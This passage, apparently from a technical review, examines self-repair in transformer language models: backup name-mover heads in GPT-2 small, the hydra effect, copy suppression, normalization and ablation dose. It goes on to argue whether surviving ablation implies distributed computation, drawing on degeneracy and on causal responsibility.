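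The method reached an AUC of 0.94. The best standard measure taken in the intact network reached 0.67, and measuring effects only after the removal reached 0.76. An AUC of 0.94 still leaves about eight other heads ranked above a typical backup, and only four of the eight backups were in the top eight places. This may be partly because $V$ squares the size of an effect, so growth from 1.0 to 1.1 adds 0.21 to the score, while growth from 0 to 0.4 adds only 0.16. Dividing the two values of $V$ instead of subtracting them put an average of 5.75 backups in the top eight.

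Whether the backups are recruited depends on which heads are removed, not only on how badly the network is disrupted. Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would make the same backups stand out. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the change in the output, and average depth in the network. On new sentences, removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the name movers.

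The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by removing the name movers, and the method being tested removes them too. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the intact network, looking for heads that attend to the correct name and copy what they attend to. The three with the largest direct effects were the known name movers. They kept five weak heads as likely backups. Three of these were on the original list, and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. Conditional co-ablation found these five with an AUC of 0.98.

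The second list also limits what the proof implies about real networks. The proof covers perfectly dormant backups and measurements of each head by itself, such as its activation or the effect of ablating it. Real backups can be detected in other ways. Ranking heads by how much attention they give the correct name reached an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity tracks the name movers' reached 0.93.

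### Copies, backups or an average

These results are hard to reconcile with averaging over the model's heads. Three of the 144 heads supply a direct effect almost as large as the entire logit difference. When they are removed, about half of the increase in the other heads' direct effects comes from eight heads, which on average attend to the correct name far more than other heads do. If all the heads contributed estimates to one large average, removing three other heads should have much the same consequences, as long as it did the same damage. The interaction between the two small groups is also larger than either group's separate effect, whereas under averaging it should be tiny.

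An average over just these eleven heads is harder to rule out. If later layers divided the heads' combined output by the number still working, losing either group might do little harm, while losing both would remove the signal. The network does rescale the residual stream before computing its final scores. Gong and colleagues tested the effect of this rescaling by fixing its factors at their values in the intact network. The backups' effects still grew about 80 percent as much, so rescaling explains only a small part of the growth.

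The evidence therefore favors spare versions of the name-moving mechanism. They act partly as parallel copies, since they already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and partly as standby backups, since their combined contribution tripled after it.

The backups' contribution also seems to grow gradually with damage to the name movers, rather than switching on at a particular level. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, from full strength to nothing. The average loss from then removing a single backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 through 0.062, 0.076 and 0.090 to 0.104.

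The eight backup heads can't all work in the same way, because each head receives input only from earlier layers. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so removing the name movers can't change their output. They can become more important only because of what happens in later layers. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only the two in layer 11 can respond to the loss of all three. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are therefore closer to weak parallel copies of the name movers, while the other six can act as standby backups.

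*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes non-additive damage from removing groups of heads as the signature of redundancy. But Erramilli found an even larger interaction between the name movers and two heads that oppose them, so a strong interaction isn't enough to show that the backups are spare mechanisms. That case depends on the backups' attention to the correct name and their growing contribution to its score.

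### How much the backups explain

The eight backups account for only part of the compensation. When the name movers were removed, the backups' combined direct effect rose by 1.11, but the remaining 133 heads' combined effect rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Some of this second increase comes from weaker suppression rather than replacement. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to heads that normally suppress the copied name and do so less once the name movers are gone.

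The eleven heads don't account for the whole behavior. With all of them removed, the logit difference in Gong and colleagues' experiment was still 1.27, and the model chose the correct name 71 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues compared the full model with their isolated circuit by removing the same sets of heads from both. For sets chosen to expose a difference, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The full model therefore contains relevant components that the circuit leaves out.

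The name "backup" describes what these heads do on one kind of sentence, and that may not be their main function. Wang and colleagues observed that most of these heads help predict the next token when a random sequence repeats. The researchers think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules, but that heads with different uses across all text can easily overlap on a narrow task.

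It is unclear why the overlap is so effective. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is dropout, which GPT-2's developers used in training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair after removing head 9.9 increased as GPT-2 small received further training on the task, and proposes that dropout and a growing number of backups might be responsible. Neither explanation has direct experimental support. Dropout isn't necessary for compensation in general, because McGrath and colleagues observed compensation in a model trained without dropout.

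### Other tasks and models

Most of the detailed evidence for backup heads comes from one small model and one type of sentence. Name movers have been found in other models too. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found name movers in Pythia models of several sizes. The heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task. But finding name movers in a model doesn't show that the model has backups for them.

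Gong and colleagues looked for compensation in GPT-2 small after removing four kinds of heads, including name movers and heads that detect repeated tokens. They compared each remaining head's score with the damage from preventing that head from responding to the removal. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but it averaged only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even for the name movers it was 0.20. The score is a poor guide to how much each head compensates, although it works well for identifying the eight known backups.

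They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with up to 8 billion weights, on a task where a random sequence of tokens repeats. *Induction heads* can predict such a sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. They removed the four strongest induction heads in each model, along with the ten other heads that scored highest. This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads.

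This test is much weaker than the one on name movers, because selecting any important heads would produce a good result, whether or not they were dormant. Choosing the ten heads by their individual ablation effects in the intact network did more damage in three of the eight models. There were also no known backup heads to compare the selected heads with. The results are consistent with backup heads in larger models but don't show that the selected heads were backups.

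*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports similarly ambiguous results in Pythia 1B. Removing the heads that attend like name movers improved accuracy on the Mary and John task by 7 percentage points, while removing a group of earlier heads lowered it by 82 points. The paper concludes that the heads resembling name movers correlate with the behavior but don't cause it. But removing both groups made the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name, which the paper takes as evidence of a second, redundant pathway. Neither an attention pattern alone nor a removal that doesn't lower accuracy can therefore establish what a head does.

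## The hydra effect and the mechanisms of self-repair

The backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for missing name movers on one type of sentence. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a larger model on a different task. They named it the *hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Their model had 7 billion weights and the same design as Chinchilla, and they trained it without dropout.

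They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by resample ablation, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured how the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token changed. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect on it, even though later layers also lost an input, which would be expected to lower the logit further.

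In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the predicted token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top token's score, lowered it less than before.

Across all prompts, the response at the middle layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 lowered the logit by only about 0.3. The size of the response followed the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variation.

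The name "hydra" suggests that other attention layers take over from the removed one, which fits some of these results better than others. When an early attention layer was removed, other attention layers played a large part in the response. Compensation was most regular when layer 23 was removed, but almost all of that response came from MLP layers that subtracted less.

### Repair without a backup

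Standing opposition can look like self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's score and a later component always subtracts 30 percent of what the head adds. Removing the head lowers the score from 0.7 to 0. This drop is 0.3 smaller than the head's direct effect of 1.0, so the 0.3 counts as self-repair even though no backup exists.

A real backup can produce the same measurement. Suppose the later component writes nothing while the head works and supplies 0.3 when the head is gone. The total then falls from 1.0 to 0.3, which again costs 0.7. If both components respond gradually, they write:

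| | Head intact | Head at half strength | Head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing component | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The output of each later component rises by 0.3 when the head fails, so the components differ only in where they start. An experimenter who records only the change can't tell them apart. Removing the later component from the intact network distinguishes them, because the network's output rises only if that component was opposing the head.

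McDougall and colleagues studied the best-known opposing component, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. This head performs *copy suppression*. When the model is about to predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. In the Mary and John task, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" and this head partly reverses the increase.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by McDougall and colleagues that shows how such suppression depends on the name movers. When a baseline value replaced the name movers' contribution to the suppressing heads' input, those heads attended about equally to both names and no longer singled out the right answer. Damage to the name movers therefore weakens the suppression of that answer.

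### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models and tested the models on general text instead of factual prompts, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied a lot between tokens. For some heads, the direct effect did not predict how much removing them would lower the correct token's score. On some tokens, the removal even raised that score. Removing one head did not give cleaner results than removing a whole layer, though they had thought it might.

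They traced part of the repair to *anti-erasure* in individual neurons of the last MLP layer. In the intact network, such a neuron partly erases what an earlier head wrote, and it erases less when the head is gone. When they removed one head from Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The layer has 11,008 neurons, so an equal share of a complete repair would be less than 0.01 percent per neuron.

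This comparison exaggerates how concentrated the repair is, because Rushing and Nanda picked out the most responsive neuron after seeing the result. They estimate that about 40 percent of the neurons also changed a little, with many of the changes canceling out. The most responsive neurons differed from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined. In three of the four models, most of the top neurons had lowered the correct token's score before the removal, but in Llama-7B typically only the top one had.

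### Repair by normalization

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no other head or MLP layer receives their output (the last MLP layer runs in parallel with the last attention layer). The only later step that could compensate is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length.

If removing a head changes $S$ to $S'$, and nothing else responds, the correct token's logit changes by

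$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and makes $S'$ smaller than $S$. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, this happened 91 percent of the time with resample ablation and every time with zero ablation.

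Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head reduces the norm of the residual stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling alone restores the other 0.19, with no change in the outputs of the remaining components.

The division also provides a weak form of the rescaling that averaging requires. If the head supplied 5 percent of the logit and 5 percent of the stream's length, as it would if every component wrote the same thing, $S/S'$ would be about 1.053 and normalization would reverse the whole loss. In the example the stream shrinks by only 2 percent, so most of the loss remains.

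Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, on the 2 percent of tokens where the head contributes most. They sometimes describe this as 30 percent of the repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if the direct effect is 0.5 and the total repair is 0.3, then 30 percent of the direct effect is 0.15, or half the repair. Before averaging, they counted values below 0 as 0 and values above 100 percent as 100 percent, so they warn that the 30 percent average might partly mean that normalization restored more than the full direct effect in 30 percent of cases.

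The estimate also depends on measuring a single logit. Normalization multiplies all the logits by the same factor, including those of wrong tokens. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the nearest wrong token has a logit of 8, normalization raises the correct token's logit by 0.2 but widens the gap between the two by only 0.04. Normalization therefore does much less to protect the model's choice between two close candidates than to restore a single token's logit.

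### Ablation as a dose

Some of the noise in self-repair may come from the ablations. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that standard ablation methods remove different amounts of a signal from one prompt to the next. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For a component whose activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, they define the *dose* of a replacement value $v$ as

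$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the true-false signal, and −1 sets the component to its value on the partner statement.

If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, replacing 6 with the midpoint, 4, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it would on an actual false statement. Resample ablation with a random donor might insert a value near 6, which barely changes the signal, or one near 2, which reverses it. The network's responses may then seem erratic because the experimenter has delivered different doses.

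In each model, replacing the values of just one or two neurons with their values from the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57 percent. An average over many neurons wouldn't depend so heavily on one or two of them. But these neurons may only pass on a verdict that many earlier components helped to compute, so the result doesn't show that the whole computation is localized.

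Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later components supported the verdict at each dose. They found that the contribution of component $r$ approximately follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes without the signal from the one or two main neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ contributes more as the signal weakens. They call these components *counterweights*, and those with a positive $\gamma_r$ *relays*. Of 81 neurons and other directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

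Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance depending on the model. This shows that the response is smooth, but it may not be exactly linear, since a quadratic curve fitted the same held-out results better. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses leveled off and the lines no longer fit.

The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues studied only components whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Choosing these components before any ablation avoided one bias, since a search for whatever changes afterward will mostly find components that seem to compensate. But they could easily have missed backups that affect the verdict in less recognizable ways.

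The term "counterweight" also covers several kinds of behavior. The fitted lines for three components of Mistral-7B, all with negative slopes, give these contributions:

| Component | Intact ($\lambda=1$) | Signal removed (0) | Signal reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in layer 31 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| Neuron in layer 24 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Direction in a layer 22 head | 0.219 | 0.302 | 0.385 |

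The neuron in layer 31 clearly shows standing opposition: it works against the verdict in the intact model and stops when the signal reverses. The neuron in layer 24 contributes almost nothing at first and then helps more and more, as a gradual backup would. The direction in layer 22 always helps, though a straight line fits its behavior less well. So a straight line with a negative slope doesn't show that a component was subtracting anything before the damage. In their general discussion of the law, Ahmad and colleagues also accept that it doesn't rule out components that respond only once the damage is severe.

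Some evidence suggests that these responses reflect connections already present in the trained network. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the main neurons' output weights tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.82 across the four models. But the alignment measure ignores sign, so it can't distinguish components that counteract the main neurons' output from those that pass it on.

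### Do the documented backups only subtract less?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the name-mover circuit. They changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behavior in earlier studies was the release of a coupling that was already active in the intact model, which seems to contradict the account of recruited backups.

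The ten heads include documented backups. Wang and colleagues identified six in these two layers, and four of them, 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9, followed the law. The slopes of the other two, 10.1 and 10.6, were not significant, although all ten heads had significant slopes under another choice of reference values. The test left out Wang and colleagues' two remaining backups, 9.0 and 9.7, which can't respond to the altered name movers. Head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues also label a backup and which appeared on Gong and colleagues' second list, followed the law too.

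The results for these heads include only their slopes, not their contributions before the intervention. But Gong and colleagues measured the eight original backups and found that, as a group, they already supported the correct name in the intact network, so they weren't subtracting from it. Both studies found a gradual response to damage.

The remaining dispute is mostly about the meaning of "backup". This evidence supports the existence of backup components that help a little at first and more as others fail, but counts against ones that switch on only after a failure.

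Standing opposition is still important in this circuit. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, has the steepest slope, at −0.886, which is about three times the slopes of the five backups combined.

The test may also underestimate the backups, because changing the dose preserves whatever the two activations have in common. At a dose of 0, the neuron in the earlier example has an activation of 4, not 0. A name mover halfway between its outputs for "Mary" and "John" may still write a signal that some name has been moved. A backup that responds to the absence of that signal would react to an ordinary ablation but barely react in this test.

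### Dividing the repair into parts

Gupta and colleagues measured several mechanisms in the same experiment. They ablated *retrieval heads*, which find the right name in the Mary and John task and raise its score, and divided the repair as follows:

$$D - H = R + B + N$$

$D$ is the total direct effect of the removed heads and $H$ is the actual fall in the logit difference, so $D-H$ is the self-repair. *Release*, $R$, is the change in what copy-suppression heads contribute. The *backup response*, $B$, is the net change in what all the other heads and MLP layers contribute, and $N$ is the effect of normalization.

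When ten retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Release contributed 0.32 and the backup response 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization. The copy-suppression heads subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so ending that subtraction couldn't by itself have produced most of the repair.

The backup response includes changes that aren't backup. For example, an MLP neuron that subtracts less after the damage adds to $B$ without replacing anything. Losses in some components also cancel gains in others, so backup heads may have contributed more or less than 0.51.

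Normalization accounts for a smaller share of self-repair in Gupta and colleagues' results than in Rushing and Nanda's, partly because Gupta and colleagues measured the difference between two logits. Ahmad and colleagues found an even smaller share, at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked. They mostly replaced activations with those from a partner statement, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

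### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models of different sizes. To compare them fairly, they removed the same amount of direct effect from each model instead of the same number of heads. When they removed 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, which left the correct name slightly further ahead than before. Pythia-12B restored only 0.12, for a net loss of 0.38.

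A second experiment on new sentences removed about 0.8 logits and measured each part of the repair. All values are in logits, and a negative loss means that the model did better after the damage:

| Model | Removed | Release | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
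| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

Repair was complete in the three smaller models, but the mechanism differed. In the smallest, copy-suppression heads did most of the repair. In the next two, they contributed almost nothing, and other heads did nearly all of it. Repair declined mostly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights, rather than steadily with model size. With only one model of each size, part of the pattern could be chance.

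In larger models, attention heads compensate for damage more than their small net response suggests. Gupta and colleagues prevented the heads that responded most helpfully from changing their outputs after the damage. In Pythia-12B, this raised the loss from 0.581 to 0.878, although the net response of the other heads had been only 0.071. The net response may be small because harmful changes in some heads cancel helpful changes in others. The helpful response also involved more heads in the larger models. One head accounted for at least 90 percent of it in the 1B model, while 34 heads did in the 12B model.

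Averaging would not predict less repair in larger models. If a network simply adds up many contributions, removing some of them changes the output by exactly their direct effect, so there is no repair at any size. If the network divides the sum by the number of contributions that remain, those make up for the whole loss on average, also at any size. Gupta and colleagues compared similar amounts of damage, so the result can't be explained by the possibility that larger networks have more heads sharing a task and are damaged less by losing ten of them.

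Weaker normalization accounts for only 12 percent of the decline in self-repair from Pythia-410M to Pythia-12B, so averaging with incomplete rescaling could explain only a small part of it. Normalization's contribution fell from 0.120 logits to 0.049, while total repair fell by about 0.59. Most of the decline came from particular heads, especially copy-suppression heads. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and 0.2 in the intact 12B model, so there was less suppression to release in the larger model.

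The pattern also held when Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits each instead of removing the heads completely. The share of the resulting damage that reached the output rose from 55 percent in Pythia-410M to 91 percent in Pythia-12B, though not steadily in between. In OPT models it rose from 41 percent at 125 million weights to 98 percent at 6.7 billion. But all these results concern one retrieval task. The Pythia models were also all trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had about one twenty-ninth as much text per weight as the smallest, and size may not be the only cause.

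### Why self-repair might arise

Self-repair is puzzling because it compensates for damage that a network never encounters in normal use, which McGrath and colleagues note seems like a waste of weights. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that can do without any one layer. They call this "natural dropout", but haven't shown that such accidents happen.

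Repair could also be a side effect of mechanisms that are useful for other reasons. Normalization wasn't designed for repair, and an opposing component may exist to correct an exaggerated prediction. Gupta and colleagues read out the Pythia models' predictions after each layer. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead over the other name rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. They hypothesize that smaller models rely more on suppression to correct this overshoot. The overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training.

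The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Comparing the correct name with the average of all other tokens, instead of with the other name, made the overshoot disappear. Two of the models that overshot, 1B and 1.4B, released almost no suppression after damage. Correcting an overshoot might explain why copy suppression exists in some models, but it can't explain self-repair in general.

Rushing and Nanda favor a broader explanation, *iterative inference*, which resembles the successive refinement that Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks. In this view, the residual stream holds a current guess, and many components reduce whatever error remains. If an early head fails to move a name, the stream still carries the information that a name is needed, and a later head that can also move names can use it. Self-repair would then not require any component dedicated to it.

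If this hypothesis is right, some heads should do less when their work already appears to be done. To test this, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into that head's own input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew with the amount they added. Other heads contributed more when given their own output. Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began moving names.

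There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to benefit from self-repair. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected backup heads, while every other component still received it. If the backups' response depended only on whether that output was present in their input, they should have responded as they do to a full ablation. On average, they barely responded or became slightly less helpful. The backups may instead respond to changes that reach them through other components, which is compatible with iterative inference but requires a more complicated signal.

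Recovery from damaged inputs may also offer a clue to self-repair. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the next number correctly even though they had been trained only on clean sequences, so tolerance of missing information can arise without training for it.

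They traced the recovery in a ten-layer model by restoring the original activations at one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring clean positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the position that makes the prediction. Removing up to all eight heads from a single layer left accuracy close to normal on average, so the recovery didn't generally depend on one group of heads.

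A model that can infer the same thing from several parts of its input may learn several ways to compute an answer, some of which could still work after an ablation. Garg and Beck, however, describe their effect as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A few intact numbers are enough to determine the rule of a sequence, so the input can contain redundant information even when the network has no redundant components.

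## The step from removable parts to distributed computation

Pruning and self-repair both show a network working without parts that it normally uses or contains. People who conclude from such results that the computation is distributed, and that averages describe it, rely on roughly this argument:

1. The network's behavior survives the loss of many parts.
2. If a function were localized in some part, losing that part would destroy the function.
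3. So the network's functions are not localized but distributed.
4. So averages describe the network well enough.

The psychologist Karl Lashley reasoned in a similar way about brains. He destroyed tissue throughout the cortex of rats, found that functions survived, and concluded that all neurons are equivalent. *Degeneracy and natural selection*, from the online notes to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, calls this a mistake and says that different structures were doing the same job. But the survival of functions doesn't establish that either, because the tissue Lashley destroyed might have been idle or had exact duplicates elsewhere.

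### Some parts, most parts or any parts

Some neural networks do keep working after losing many of their parts. Doimo and colleagues' image networks, for example, still classified well after losing a random half of their last hidden layer, without retraining. But "survives the loss of many parts" could mean that a network survives the loss of one particular set of parts, of almost any set of that size, or of every set of that size.

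Pruning shows only that at least one set of parts is expendable, which would also be true if half the network were idle. Random removal tests whether almost any set is expendable. But nobody can test every set, and random samples can easily miss a small set that the network needs. If we delete 1 percent of a network's neurons at random, we remove four particular neurons together, such as the four in Llama, only about once in 100 million attempts.

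The argument also switches between two kinds of measurement. The behavior that survives is usually measured by a total score, such as accuracy over 365 kinds of place, while the function that might be localized is specific, such as recognizing bedrooms. Removing Zhou and colleagues' bed detector barely changed total accuracy but clearly damaged the recognition of bedrooms. The total alone would have given no evidence about where that function was.

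### Functions with more than one location

It makes sense that a function localized in one part of a network would be lost with that part, because nothing else carries out the computation. McGrath and colleagues call it natural to expect that removing an important component will harm performance, and say that this even seems a reasonable definition of importance. Super weights fit this expectation, since removing them harms performance.

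But a function can be localized in more than one place, as with parallel copies or a standby backup, and then losing one location does no harm. The premise holds only for a function with a single location and no substitute.

Removing an idle part leaves the part that carries out the function in place, so the premise doesn't apply, even if it is true. In their 2006 work on biological networks, Ay and Krakauer avoid this confusion by splitting robustness into how much a part contributed before its removal and how much the network's function changed afterward. For an idle part, both are zero. A network is robust in a more interesting sense if the contribution was large and the change is small, as with the name movers in GPT-2 small.

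The corrected premise implies that if removing a part did little harm, that part was not the only one that could perform the function. This is much weaker than the claim that the function is distributed.

### Degeneracy

A function with no irreplaceable part might still not be spread evenly over many similar parts. It might instead rely on what biologists call *degeneracy*, which Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) define in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. They use "redundancy" only when the elements are identical, a narrower sense than most machine learning researchers give it. Edelman and Joseph Gally developed the idea of degeneracy in a 2001 article on degeneracy and complexity in biological systems.

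*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article about the immune system, uses boats to illustrate the difference between duplicate and degenerate parts. Two engines on a boat are duplicates, while sails and oars are degenerate because they are different parts that can each move the boat. Both engines stop if the fuel runs out, but the oars still work when there is no wind for the sails.

Suppose two components compute $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ from an input $x$. They are duplicates if $g_1(x) = g_2(x)$ for every input, and degenerate if they agree on some set of inputs $D$ and differ elsewhere. An experimenter whose test sentences all come from $D$ can't tell whether the components are duplicates or degenerate.

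Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, imagines a neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which help a later component predict the names of countries. If a question contains both kinds of terms, either neuron might be enough. On a question about rivers, only the geographical one would help. An experimenter who removed the geographical neuron could therefore find it redundant or necessary, depending on the questions used.

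Most of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small also do something different on other text, so they look more like distinct parts that can do the same job than like duplicates.

*Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) describes degenerate parts as both functionally redundant and functionally independent. Whitacre reports that when Tononi and colleagues increased degeneracy in simulated neural networks, complexity, as they measured it, always rose substantially. Complexity was low both when the neurons fired independently and when the whole population was strongly correlated. Degenerate parts fall between these extremes. They overlap enough to replace one another sometimes, but not enough to be treated as identical in an average.

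### Overdetermination and responsibility

Philosophers have long debated questions like whether a component is still responsible for an answer that a backup would have produced anyway. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains it, an event $e$ causally depends on another event $c$ if $e$ would not have happened without $c$. Mueller points out that researchers take this idea for granted in ablation experiments, and that it has trouble with backup causes.

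*Overdetermination* occurs when several causes are each sufficient for an effect. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone. Parallel copies have the same structure.

A standby backup has the structure of *preemption*, in which one cause acts and thereby keeps another from acting. For example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The death doesn't depend on the assassin who fired, because the other would have fired instead, but she still caused it.

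Lewis solves this by following the chain of events. Once the bullet is in the air, the other assassin has already held back, so the death now depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the assassin who fired it. Measuring a direct effect in a transformer works the same way, because it excludes the backups' response. It identifies what produced the answer in the intact network, while an ordinary ablation tests whether the network could have produced it some other way.

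Mueller says that in cases of preemption, simple ablation would find the usual component and miss only the backup. But if the backup is perfect, ablation would miss the usual component too, because removing it changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found the name movers through their direct effects, and would have had a harder time finding them with ordinary ablation.

Lewis thought that symmetrical overdetermination, as with the two rocks, gave no clear judgments to test a theory against. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a way of assigning shares, which he developed with Hana Chockler. Count the smallest number of changes, $N$, that would make the outcome depend on the part in question. The part's *degree of responsibility* is then

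$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five votes have to change before any one of the remaining votes is decisive, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

We can apply this to some simple networks. In the rows with added contributions, the correct token wins if its score is above a rival's fixed score of 2:

| Arrangement | Changes needed first | Responsibility of each part |
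|---|---|---|
| One part with no substitute | 0 | 1 |
| Four parallel copies | 3 | 1/4 |
| Ten contributions of 0.3 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 100 contributions of 0.03 | 33 | 1/34 |
| Parity of 100 values | 0 | 1 |

Each part's responsibility is small when many parts make small contributions, as one would hope. But each of the four copies gets the same share as each of the ten contributions, so the share can't be used to tell whether parts duplicate one another or add up. In parity, which depends equally on every part, each part is fully responsible.

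The result also depends on what the model of the situation includes, as Halpern accepts. If we record only whether a component and its standby backup are present, they look like two copies, each with a responsibility of 1/2. If we also record what the backup writes, we can hold that output at its value in the intact network, where the backup writes nothing. The answer then depends on the usual component without any other change, so that component's responsibility is 1 and the backup's is 0.

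Halpern distinguishes responsibility from *blame*, which is a part's expected responsibility given what one knows. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one. That marksman's responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each marksman's blame is 1/10.

Averages over random removals have the same weakness. If one of ten heads supplies an entire signal $g$, removing a head at random reduces the signal by $g/10$ on average. If each of the ten supplies a tenth of it, the average loss is also $g/10$. A signal can therefore appear evenly spread across heads only because the experimenter doesn't know which head matters.

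It isn't clear how often large language models contain exact copies. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had documented preemption in them but not simultaneous overdetermination, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. This is a reason to be cautious about strict parallel copies but only weak evidence for averaging, because most searches remove one component at a time and would miss exact copies.

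### When averages are good enough

The last step of the argument can be right even where the earlier steps fail. An insurer can predict the number of house fires in a year without assuming that houses are interchangeable. In the same way, an average might be enough to predict accurately how a model's total score falls under random damage, even if each function is carried out in a few locations of its own. That could be accurate enough for someone deciding how large a model to train.

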